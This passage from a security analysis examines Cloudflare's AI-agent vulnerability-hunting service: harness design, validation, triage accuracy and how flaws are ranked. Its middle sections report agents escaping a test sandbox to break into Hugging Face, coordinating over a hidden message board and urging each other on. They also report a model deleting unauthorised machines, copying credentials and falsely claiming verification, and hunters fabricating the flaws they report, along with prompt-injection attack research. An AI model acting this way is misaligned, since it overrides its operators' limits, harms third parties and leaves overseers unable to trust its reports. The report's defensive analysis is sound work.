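Sanderson and colleagues write that the harness treats source code, logs and request metadata as evidence to inspect, not as instructions. That is a sensible design, but Cloudflare has published no test of how reliably the models follow this rule. Research on similar systems suggests that they sometimes won't. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, planted instructions in outside material used by the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and got the tools to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The inventors of most of these defences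 had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

Newer models are better at resisting hostile instructions hidden in search results and the output of other tools. On a test of this in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Sol scored 0.910 out of 1, up from 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.423 for GPT-5.1. On an older set of attacks through connected apps, it scored 1.000. But these were known attacks, and a real attacker can write new ones. The system card has no result for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

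If 0.910 is the share of attacks that Sol resisted, about one in eleven succeeded. If ten agents read the same planted text and each had an independent 9 percent chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one would obey is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent. Real agents running the same model would not be independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but a harness with many agents still gives an attacker many chances.

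Limits on tools matter more than the model's resistance to prompt injection because they still apply after an injection succeeds. An agent with no network access can't send the code to a stranger, even if it follows instructions planted in a comment. Tool limits don't help when planted text causes a hunter to overlook a flaw, because the agent does nothing forbidden. A second search, preferably by another model, would catch some of these missed flaws if the comments were removed first.

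### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Sol took part, but an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access, but the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to send requests to the internet and used it as a message board to share discoveries.

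Some agents then looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

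OpenAI missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised against stopping the test, saying it was unnecessary. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

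*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies tasks that looked impossible as one of the causes of the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from a set that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. A hunter faces a similar problem if it is told to prove a flaw that doesn't exist, so the harness should accept "no flaw found" as a valid result.

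The incident is also relevant to prompt injection, because OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, and within six minutes another posted a message telling it to go ahead. A harness that passes notes between agents should treat those notes as untrusted too.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

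Models can also go beyond what the user wants during ordinary work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 does this more often than GPT-5.5. It took records of coding sessions by its own staff, had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue them from the same points with simulated tools, and used a monitoring model to rate their actions. Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

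OpenAI also describes cases from real internal use. In one, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. In another, it searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. It also reported that it had verified an equation when it had not.

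OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to a strong tendency to push tasks to completion and partly to treating actions as allowed unless they are clearly forbidden. Prompts that stress persistence can make it worse, which is a concern for a harness designed to keep searching for vulnerabilities. The comparison used Sol, not GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber's result in the honeypot test gives little reason to expect it to behave better.

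Several of Cloudflare's limits would reduce the harm from an agent that goes wrong. A strict access policy should block it from deleting the wrong machine or using a credential from outside the investigation. Redaction can remove some credentials before the model sees them. Checks outside the model can expose a false claim that a patch works, and the agent can't deploy the patch itself.

These limits might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had permission to use Artifactory, so a policy that only checked whether they were calling an approved service could have let many of their requests through. The environment also needs network barriers that still work if an approved tool has a flaw. Logs help only if someone with the authority to stop the run reads them promptly.

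### What to settle in writing before the first scan

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* advises buyers to examine what data such tools can access, where a person must approve an action, and who will independently verify the results. For Cloudflare's service, the agreement should answer more specific questions:

- Which repositories, branches and shared libraries may Cloudflare investigate, and does anyone else own part of that code?
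- When does Cloudflare's access start and end, and who can stop an investigation immediately?
- May Cloudflare use Workers logs, and from what dates?
- What does redaction remove, and who tests it before real data reaches the model?
- How long does OpenAI keep prompts and answers, does Zero Data Retention cover this project, and may OpenAI's staff read flagged content?
- Does AI Gateway store the prompts and answers, and when will Cloudflare delete the code, logs and findings?
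- In which region will OpenAI process the data?
- Which tools do the agents have, can they run code or reach the internet, and who must approve any addition?
- Do separate investigations share storage or credentials?
- Who reviews the tool-call log during a scan, and will the customer receive a copy?
- How soon must Cloudflare tell the customer if an agent goes outside the agreed scope?

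## Finding flaws and checking that they are real

Once the scope is set, Cloudflare's agents identify the code that handles each live route, search it for flaws and test whether the flaws are real. Cloudflare has described the searching and testing in most detail for its internal harness, and the customer service may work differently.

### From live routes to source code

The reconnaissance agent starts with the snapshot of traffic and security events from Web Assets and the WAF, and connects each route to the code that handles it. In an online shop, for example, it might find that POST /orders leads to a function that checks the shopper's login and writes the order to a database. A hunter can start at that function without first reading the whole repository.

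The mapping is simplest for Workers, because Cloudflare can retrieve their source and routes itself. According to Sanderson and colleagues, Cloudflare links the code under review to the routes it serves in production by matching the source and routes to Web Assets and to request data from its monitoring product, Workers Observability. For an application that runs elsewhere, the repository that the customer provides may not match the live site. If the site still runs last month's release, hunters may report flaws that aren't live yet and miss others that developers have fixed in the repository but not on the site. The customer should specify which version is in production.

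Agents can look up traffic data throughout the investigation. Code behind busy routes gets stricter scrutiny, and a hunter may look more closely at a recently attacked route. But an attempted attack doesn't show that a flaw exists, because automated tools routinely probe websites for flaws the sites don't have. Cloudflare therefore requires evidence in the source code for every finding.

Quiet routes may get too little attention as a result. An online shop's administration page with three visits a week could let an attacker do more damage than its busiest product page. Cloudflare has not published how it divides hunters between busy and quiet routes, so it is worth asking for a list of the routes that no hunter examined.

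It is also unclear how much a map of the application helps a strong model find flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on about 150 files of a production codebase whose flaws were not public at the time. In one experiment, they gave four of the models a map of which functions call which. With the map, the smallest model found an average of 25.5 flaws per run instead of 21. GPT-5.5 found 80 instead of 86.5, a difference within the usual variation between runs, and its share of false reports fell from 6.5 to 5.3 percent. A map of functions differs from a map of live routes, but the result suggests that Cloudflare's traffic data may be more useful for ranking flaws than for finding them.

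### Why one coding agent is not enough

Cloudflare's engineers began this work in 2025 by asking an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. The agent reported some, but Cloudflare concluded that it left most of the code unexamined.

Coding agents suit a single continuous job, such as building a feature. They read a lot of code, form one hypothesis and keep working on it. Looking for vulnerabilities means asking thousands of small, separate questions. A human researcher might check one feature for command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a command on the server, then start again with another feature or kind of attack. An agent that follows one idea at a time gets through very few of these questions.

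Its context window also fills up. The agent software condenses earlier material to make room, and flaws the agent has already found can be lost. In Cloudflare's tests, this happened about an hour into a session. A crash meant starting over, and an agent working in one repository couldn't see how other applications used that repository's code. Cloudflare still considers a single agent useful when a researcher already has a lead and wants help following it.

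Single agents did better in other research. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two general coding agents on 265 known flaws of eight kinds in C, C++ and Java projects. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 165 of them (62 percent), and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 192 (72 percent). Of the 110 flaws in C and C++ projects, Codex found 66, while one purpose-built research tool found 2 and another found none, both also running GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the tools' fixed workflows, so a harness can also reduce the number of flaws a good model finds.

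These flaws were public, so the models may have seen them in training, and the test covered only eight kinds. The results also support Cloudflare's concern about context. Both agents tended to miss flaws in larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, neither noticed the project's own function for allocating memory, so neither saw that the code failed to release that memory. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, Codex found 90 percent of memory leaks, up from 68 percent, and Claude Code found 96 percent, up from 80 percent. A reconnaissance stage should supply this kind of knowledge.

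### How the harness divides the work

Cloudflare developed its internal harness from a "skill", a file with about 450 lines of instructions for a coding agent to carry out a security audit in one session. Its engineers turned each phase of the skill into a separate agent, and in about six weeks they had a system that could scan 128 repositories.

Three reconnaissance agents read a repository in parallel and write a description of how to build the program, where outside data enters and where the trust boundaries are. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, such as from a visitor's browser to the server. The harness has about ten built-in classes of attack, and the agents can add others that suit the repository.

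Each hunter then receives one class of attack and one small area of code, along with the description and notes on what earlier hunters covered. Telling the model to look for command injection in a particular function works better than telling it to find vulnerabilities in the repository, because the broader instruction makes it wander. Cloudflare keeps each agent's usage below a quarter of its context window. A hunter that notices something suspicious outside its area can start a second hunter there and return to its own task. About 9 percent of tasks begin this way, although the share ranges from almost none to a fifth depending on the model.

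The agents' memory is in a database. The harness saves findings as they arrive, so a crash loses only the task in progress, and any stage can resume later. Cloudflare's engineers warn that an AI provider's server sometimes returns an error message as ordinary text in a response marked as successful. Unless the harness reads that text, it will record a task that never ran as one that found nothing.

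The harness decides where to look again by dividing a repository into a grid of code areas and attack classes. An agent looks for cells that hunters have barely examined and creates new tasks to cover them. The harness also repeats any hunt that ends with no findings, because an unusually quick and empty result often means that a tool has crashed. But repeating a hunt on sound code creates another opportunity for a false positive. Cloudflare's engineers found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, usually with words like "possibly" or "in theory".

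When a flaw is in a shared library, a tracing agent follows the calls in each repository that uses the library to see whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw. If it can, the agent sends new hunters to that repository. Cloudflare's engineers consider this the most important stage because it separates flaws that attackers can reach from those they can't.

Cloudflare recommends that teams building their own harness start with just a database and stages for reconnaissance, hunting and validation, and add other stages only when their absence causes problems. Its engineers also connected Semgrep, a conventional scanner that matches code against patterns, but the hunters never used it in a month of runs.

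### What a single run misses

Repeating the whole search also finds more bugs. Cloudflare estimates that one run of the original skill found about half the bugs that several runs found together, and that it tended to find the simpler ones. One run's share of all the bugs in the code would be lower, because the estimate counts only bugs that at least one run found.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar effect. Sol found 101 confirmed security flaws in its first run and 89 in its second, with 70 appearing in both. That makes 120 distinct flaws, and each run found 79 percent of them on average. All 24 combinations together found 265 flaws (by coincidence the same number as in Li and colleagues' test), so Sol's two runs missed at least 55 percent of the flaws present. No combination found more than 60.4 percent of the 265 in two runs, and 14.3 percent were found by only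 one model.

Tests on web software show the same inconsistency. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave consistent results across three identical runs, although Gemini came close. A single scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an application is safe.

Real flaws may appear more consistently across repeated runs than false ones. The security company Snyk found some support for this in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which compared models' reports with those of its own scanner, Snyk Code. Of the 158 model findings that matched one of the scanner's, 85 percent appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 14 percent appeared in all five, and half appeared just once. But a finding that doesn't match may be a real flaw that the scanner missed, so a team that kept only recurring findings would probably lose some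 of the subtle flaws that justify using a model.

### Cost and running time

Cloudflare has not published what its scans cost in dollars, but it says that hunting takes almost all of the computing budget. Each extra pass to fill gaps costs about half as much as the first hunt, so two extra passes roughly double the cost. Cloudflare limits the number of tasks for each repository and runs between 50 and 200 agents at a time, which lets it spend more on repositories that keep producing real flaws.

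A typical repository of about 30,000 lines takes three to four hours to scan and yields around 100 findings. Removing duplicates and checking the findings against the production environment takes up to three more hours and leaves about 80. The longest scan of a complex repository took just over 14 hours. Cloudflare therefore scans its repositories periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper harnesses for checking each code change. These times are for Cloudflare's own code, not customers' applications.

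In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, Sol cost $0.87 per confirmed flaw and found an average of 95 flaws per run, or about $83 for the 150 files. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, found an average of 105.5 per run at $0.11 each, or about $12, but a higher share of its reports were false. These costs cover the search and the model's check of its own findings, but not the independent review and proof that followed. The test did not include GPT-5.6-Cyber, but at similar prices per token, its longer reasoning would probably make it more expensive than Sol.

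### Proving that a flaw is real

Cloudflare tunes its hunters to report too much, because a weak finding may become serious when an attacker combines it with others. Without strict checks, engineers would receive too many worthless reports. Some hunters edited the source code to make their attack work, then reported the flaw they had created. Others wrote a test showing only that a function meant to run commands does so, and rated this as critical. Others reported attacks that worked but gained the attacker nothing, such as a user with permission to write to a database writing to it.

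The internal harness has a rule for each of these. To file a finding, a hunter must start the report form by naming the attacker and stating which boundary the attack crosses or which assumption it breaks. In the database example, the attacker crosses no boundary, so the finding fails. The hunter must also propose a patch and supply a proof of concept, written as a test that runs against the original code so that the hunter can't create the flaw itself.

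Ordinary code then confirms that the files and paths in the report exist and that the test and the patch are at least valid code. This catches invented references but not bad reasoning about real ones. Finally, a validator agent, which can't file findings of its own, reads the code again and tries to disprove the hunter's claim. Cloudflare found this much more effective than telling a single agent to be careful.

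A proof can be wrong even when it runs on unmodified code. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a test program containing a memory error, then blames the resulting crash on the software it was testing. Because the target's code is unchanged, Cloudflare's rule would not catch this mistake unless the validator also checked where the crash happened. Hunters also sometimes prove a flaw by compiling a short piece of a program separately, and that piece may fail on input that the rest of the application would have rejected.

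Requiring a proof can also mean dismissing real flaws. Cloudflare's engineers write that they treat a finding without a working proof of concept as fake, but some real flaws are hard to trigger in a test environment. One agent couldn't finish its proof without a machine running FreeBSD, a less common operating system, so it asked for one. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at IBM Research that reported 2,933 findings in 14 programs. Running the programs produced evidence for 644 of the findings, or 22 percent. The system records "could not be tested" separately from "not exploitable". Cloudflare's own figures include a similar category for plausible findings that a person still has to reproduce, so in practice the company is less strict than its rule suggests. Keeping a separate list of untested findings is useful in any investigation,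 because a real flaw may lack a proof if the right test machine wasn't available.

### Cloudflare's funnel of findings

In June, Cloudflare published totals for all the scans of its own code up to that point.

| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery harness | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Shared pool, after another harness added its findings | 13,841 |
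| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Wrong repository or low risk | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

About 58 percent of the candidates passed validation. The other 8,742 include those that the validator disproved, but also duplicates, findings that needed manual reproduction and some that Cloudflare handled elsewhere.

The second half of the funnel is a separate triage system, which collects findings from several harnesses. It removes more findings as duplicates than for any other reason. Duplicates are hard to spot because two reports may describe the same mistake in different words and point to different lines. Checking every pair of findings would take about 96 million comparisons, too many for a language model, so ordinary code uses file names, functions and unusual words to draw up a short list of likely matches. An agent then decides whether one fix would resolve them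 all. Another agent checks whether each flaw still exists in the latest code and matters in production, which also affects its ranking.

Cloudflare puts the overall reduction at roughly 65 percent, which matches the drop from 20,799 findings to 7,245. The smaller number may also include some findings from the other harness, so the reduction for the discovery harness alone is at least 65 percent and probably a little more.

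These figures show how many findings passed Cloudflare's checks, but the checks can accept false positives and reject real flaws. To measure their accuracy, engineers would need to count the false positives in a random sample of the 7,245 accepted findings and the real flaws in a sample of the rejected ones. Cloudflare has published neither figure. It does report that the share of findings rejected at the first validation stage fell from 40 to 11 percent, which it credits to better information from reconnaissance, but a more lenient validator would have produced the same fall.

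Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own reports in a new session and discard those it now classified as incorrect. They then checked 1,232 reports that 12 of the models had discarded and found that 680 (55 percent) were correct. Some of the 680 only repeated a defect that the model had kept in another report. Even so, validation removed 455 real defects, about one in ten, and kept 3,979. These totals include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and they count a defect once for each run that found it.

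The number of flaws the hunters missed is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real codebase, so Cloudflare claims no miss rate. Its engineers track whether new runs still find new bugs, which they do, and how much of the grid the hunters have covered. The hunters can still miss flaws in the parts they have covered.

### How accurate is AI triage?

Elastic, a search and security software company, runs a bug bounty programme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. The programme received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, which Elastic attributes to AI tools that make reports easier to write. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a system based on Anthropic's Claude that triages each report in eight stages for about $2. The system agreed with the decisions of Elastic's engineers on 85 percent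 of 764 past reports.

That result is less impressive than it appears. The system rejects roughly 70 percent of reports at the analysis stage. If the engineers rejected a similar share, a program that rejected every report would agree with them about 70 percent of the time. In an earlier sample of 300 reports, the engineers had accepted only 68 percent of the reports that the system accepted. Elastic also tuned its rules on its full archive of more than 3,300 reports and does not say whether it excluded the 764. It plans to publish results for new reports once it has enough.

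The system also differs from Cloudflare's hunters because it judges claims that somebody else has made. It is still a close comparison for validation, and its results support Cloudflare's insistence on proof, because a report can convince a model and still fail when the attack is run. When the system tried to reproduce reports that had passed its analysis, it succeeded about half the time. Some of the failed reports came from researchers who had tested an old version, and others described expected behaviour.

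Tests on labelled samples show how well models judge code without running it. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex 5.3 caught 82 percent of the vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 percent but wrongly flagged 36 percent.

A false-positive rate of 15 percent would make reports less reliable on real code than in that test, because about half the test samples were vulnerable and real code has far fewer flaws. Suppose an application has 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. A model with Codex 5.3's results would find 82 of those and wrongly flag about 1,515 of the others, so only about one report in 20 would be real.

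Li and colleagues ran several agents on 24 current open-source projects and modules and found large differences in how often their reports were wrong. Claude Code was wrong in 74 percent of its reports on C and C++ code and 82 percent of those on Java. Codex was wrong in only 9 percent and 32 percent, but it made just 22 reports on C and C++ and 22 on Java. The researchers also used Codex to judge which reports were correct, including its own. They checked 621 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 94 percent. CodeQL, a widely used conventional scanner, had error rates similar to Claude Code's, at 86 percent on C and C++ and 77 percent on Java.

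Newer models appear to do better. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, later checks rejected or could not confirm only 5.9 percent of the security flaws that Sol still classified as real after reviewing its own work. The figure ranged from 5.5 to 34.5 percent across the 24 combinations tested. The researchers confirmed flaws by running proofs of concept, but the project's maintainers might still consider some of them acceptable risks.

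### Does another model check GPT-5.6-Cyber?

Cloudflare's internal system used one model for the whole discovery harness, so the first validator ran on the same model as the hunters but had a different task. A completely different model then triaged the findings that passed validation. Cloudflare's engineers argued that this gave them an unbiased check.

Sanderson and colleagues say the customer service uses GPT-5.6-Cyber for both hunting and validation, but they don't say whether an independent model then reviews the results. They briefly describe validation as including checks of the proposed fixes and a risk rating, but don't mention the June requirements for a proof of concept and a validator that can't file findings. Those requirements may well apply, since Cloudflare calls the internal system a pillar of the service. Cloudflare's staff also review the output before the customer sees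 it, which provides a check that doesn't depend on any model.

A model can judge its own findings reasonably well if it starts a new session. Sol's rate of false reports was low after it reviewed its own findings in a new session, with instructions to be sceptical. The review kept about 98 percent of the real defects Sol had found. The false reports that remained, 5.9 percent, came to light only when a model from another family reviewed the findings and the researchers tried to prove them. Sol's results are the closest available evidence of how well GPT-5.6-Cyber would judge its own findings, although its extra training may have changed how it judges.

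Some evidence suggests that a second model improves the search itself, but it is not conclusive. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and technical writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7 percent. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude. Song also did not measure how well reviewers rejected false claims, which is a validator's main task.

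A model from another company would provide a more independent check on GPT-5.6-Cyber than Sol would. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), models that share the same base can have nearly identical patterns of error, and models from one company may share habits of refusal and judgement. A model from another company could still make some of the same mistakes, because in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* every model flagged some of the same harmless samples as vulnerable.

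Elastic makes its review partly independent without using a second company's model. Its reviewing agent, which also runs on Claude, must assess a report before it can see the first agent's analysis. Early versions of the system adopted the researcher's wording without checking it in over 30 percent of analyses. A validator that reads a hunter's confident explanation first could also accept it without checking.

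A customer can ask Cloudflare which model validates the findings and whether that model is given the hunter's reasoning before it reads the code. Asking for the proof of concept behind each serious finding is even more useful, because the customer's own engineers can run it on a test copy of the application and get a result that doesn't depend on any model's assessment.

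## Deciding which flaw to fix first

A scan of one of Cloudflare's own repositories typically leaves about 80 checked findings, too many for engineers to fix at once. Security teams usually rank vulnerabilities with four methods, but two work only for flaws with CVE numbers, which newly found flaws in private code don't have. Cloudflare's service adds evidence from its network, which can reveal exposed flaws but can also be misleading.

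### What the usual methods measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures a flaw's severity, meaning how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. An analyst records whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, and whether the attacker needs an account or another person's help. The analyst also rates the damage to confidentiality, data accuracy and system availability. A formula turns these answers into a score from 0 to 10.

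Suppose a logged-in shopper can read other people's orders by changing the order number in a web address. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, the calculation is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 (works over a network) × 0.77 (low complexity) × 0.62 (needs an ordinary account) × 0.85 (needs no help) ≈ 2.84
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 (serious loss of confidentiality and no other damage) ≈ 3.60

The sum is about 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5, or medium severity. The calculation doesn't require a CVE number, so a person or an AI agent can score a private flaw the same way. They may disagree on the answers, though. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 196 professional CVSS users whose ratings differed from one another's and sometimes from their own earlier ones.

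The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model updates its scores daily, using evidence such as published exploit code, online mentions and observed attacks. Version 5, released on 15 June 2026, covers all published CVEs, more than 318,000 in total, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. EPSS does not score unpublished flaws.

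The US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for listing a flaw: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear way to fix the problem. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts only 1,513 entries, while Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

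Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads to a recommended action instead of a score. In CISA's version, an analyst considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how an attack would affect the organisation's work and the public's well-being. The four possible results are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. CISA advises organisations to fix flaws in the Act group as soon as possible and flaws in the two Track groups on their normal schedule.

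A company can use SSVC for private code, but it has to judge the exploitation question itself. A hunter's proof of concept isn't public, so the answer may be "none". But *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a well-known method of exploitation counts the same as a public proof of concept. That would cover many cases of SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database command.

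| Method | What it measures | Can it rate a private flaw with no CVE number? |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity | Yes |
| EPSS | Estimated chance of exploitation within 30 days | No |
| KEV catalogue | Whether attackers have already exploited the flaw | No |
| SSVC | How urgently a particular organisation should act | Yes |

### How much work exploitation forecasts save

EPSS and the KEV catalogue are still useful for the open-source libraries inside an application, because flaws in those libraries often have CVE numbers. Fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS can mean acting on more than half of all published CVEs, according to Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS. Attackers will exploit only a small fraction of those. The company says that EPSS lets teams cover at least as much risk with far less work.

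An independent test by Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), *Ties at the Top*, gave mixed results. It imagined a team that could examine only 5 percent of new CVEs, ranked by either EPSS or CVSS score 30 days after publication, and checked which CVEs entered the KEV catalogue in the following 180 days. Of 38,368 CVEs from March to December 2025, 40 entered the catalogue. The team would have caught 16 of them with EPSS, 5 with CVSS and about 2 by choosing at random. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, but these numbers are too small to show which is better.

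More than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were in neither selection. CVSS also left many flaws tied. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on its list went to flaws that scored 9.8, and the researchers had to choose among them by publication date. A team with 78 critical findings also has to choose among flaws with the same rating, and evidence about exposure would be a better tiebreaker than a date.

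High EPSS scores before an attack are also uncommon. Koscinski and colleagues looked at monthly scores for 1,226 entries in the KEV catalogue and found that only 19.9 percent had reached a 50 percent probability before CISA listed them. Another 22.4 percent had no score at all before listing. A team could catch more of these flaws by setting a lower threshold, and the study used scores from 2021 to 2024, before version 4. Version 5 appears to be better still, as its makers report a performance score of 0.633, up from 0.514. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Even so, EPSS is safer for choosing what to fix early than for deciding what to ignore.

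The methods measure different things, so combining their scores doesn't solve the problem. When Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, only five appeared in all four top-100 lists. They advise organisations not to average the scores, but to interpret them using their own knowledge, such as how important a system is. Cloudflare's service applies the same idea to network traffic.

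### How Cloudflare ranks findings

Cloudflare first rates a flaw based on the source code, and heavy traffic or active probing can then raise the rating. Sanderson and colleagues say that a lack of existing protection also helps make a flaw a priority. They describe how network evidence can raise a rating, but not how it could lower one. Cloudflare has not published the thresholds or the weight of each kind of evidence, or said whether the initial rating is a CVSS score.

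To prioritize flaws in its own code, Cloudflare supplements traffic data with an agent that searches internal documentation, tickets, configuration and other records. The agent separates flaws that attackers can exploit now from real flaws that they can't currently reach. Cloudflare contrasts this with compliance rules that set deadlines by CVSS score alone, such as 30 days for every high-severity flaw. Fixes for about 10 of the 80 findings from a typical repository are fast-tracked and reach production within 5 days. The rest take 15 to 20 days.

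Cloudflare has not described a similar search of customers' internal records. Customers should therefore tell Cloudflare what it can't learn from their traffic, such as which routes handle refunds or which tools their staff no longer use.

### An illustrative ranking

The findings and the formula in this example are invented, because Cloudflare has published no formula. Each finding starts with its CVSS score. It gains 2 points if its route receives more than 10,000 requests a day and another 2 if the firewall recorded attack events on that route in the past week. If an existing rule blocks the attack, the finding gains no points.

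| Finding in an online shop | Severity | Requests per day | Attack events in past week | Existing rule | Order by severity | Score with context | Order with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection in an old import tool | 9.8 | 0 | 0 | None | 1 | 9.8 | 2 |
| SQL injection in product search | 9.1 | 400,000 | 1,900 | Blocks the attack | 2 | 9.1 | 3 |
| Staff can make themselves administrators | 8.8 | 3 | 0 | None | 3 | 8.8 | 4 |
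| Shoppers can read other people's orders | 6.5 | 120,000 | 340 | None | 4 | 10.5 | 1 |

The order flaw moves from last to first because it is on a busy, unprotected route with recent attack activity. But if heavy traffic and attacks added only 1 point each, it would score 8.5 and stay last. The ranking depends on the weights, so a customer should ask which evidence raised each rating and by how much.

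The import tool stays near the top because this formula, like the method Cloudflare describes, can raise ratings but not lower them. That position is reasonable until someone checks whether the tool is running. The fix can wait if it isn't, but if it is, this may be the most urgent of the four flaws, since a single request could let an attacker run commands on the server.

The SQL injection flaw also needs a fix, even though a rule blocks the known attack. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) warns that an AI model can keep rewriting an attack until it gets past a firewall.

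### Where network evidence can mislead

The staff page in the example receives only three requests a day, but an attacker with a staff account would need just one to become an administrator. Cloudflare says in its press release that the service brings urgent problems forward "without leaving quiet vulnerabilities in the dark". If network evidence can only raise ratings, a flaw on a route with little traffic keeps its initial rating and stays on the list. It can still move down as other flaws' ratings rise, and a team that never gets past the top ten may not fix it. Setting aside some engineering time for severe flaws on these routes would prevent this.

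Traffic that doesn't pass through Cloudflare causes a different error. If a delivery company's system connects directly to the shop's server, Cloudflare can't count those requests, and a busy route may appear unused. The customer can add the route to Web Assets by hand, but this doesn't supply the missing traffic data. The ranking should show this traffic as unknown, not zero. These routes may deserve a higher priority because Cloudflare's firewall can't protect requests that never reach it.

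Random scanning can make a harmless route look like a target. Cloudflare describes AI-assisted attacks as fast and indiscriminate, so attack events may rise across a whole site without being good evidence about any one flaw. Sanderson and colleagues write that a path with many detections may count as critical, which could make this problem worse. If all 340 events on the shop's order route were attempts at SQL injection, they would have nothing to do with the missing check that lets shoppers read other people's orders. Without the 2 points for attacks, that flaw would score 8.5 and return to last place.

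Cloudflare's machine-learning firewall could also easily miss real attacks, because it scores requests by how closely they resemble past attacks. Someone stealing orders, for example, would send requests that differ from a normal shopper's only in the order number. Counting only the events that match the type of flaw would reduce false alarms, but attackers could still be exploiting a flaw that had no matching events.

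A minor flaw can also become serious when combined with others. A page that reveals staff login names would normally get a low rating. But if the login page also allows unlimited password guesses, an attacker could use those names to break into a staff account and then exploit the administrator flaw. For this reason, Cloudflare tunes its internal hunters to report small flaws, but it has not described how its service for customers ranks combinations of flaws. A reviewer should look for findings that supply what another attack needs, such as an account or a secret, and rate the whole attack as well as each flaw.

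### Does checking reachability reduce the work?

Reachability analysis checks whether an application can run the vulnerable code. It serves a similar purpose to Cloudflare's matching of code to live routes, but it usually relies on a map of which functions call which rather than on traffic.

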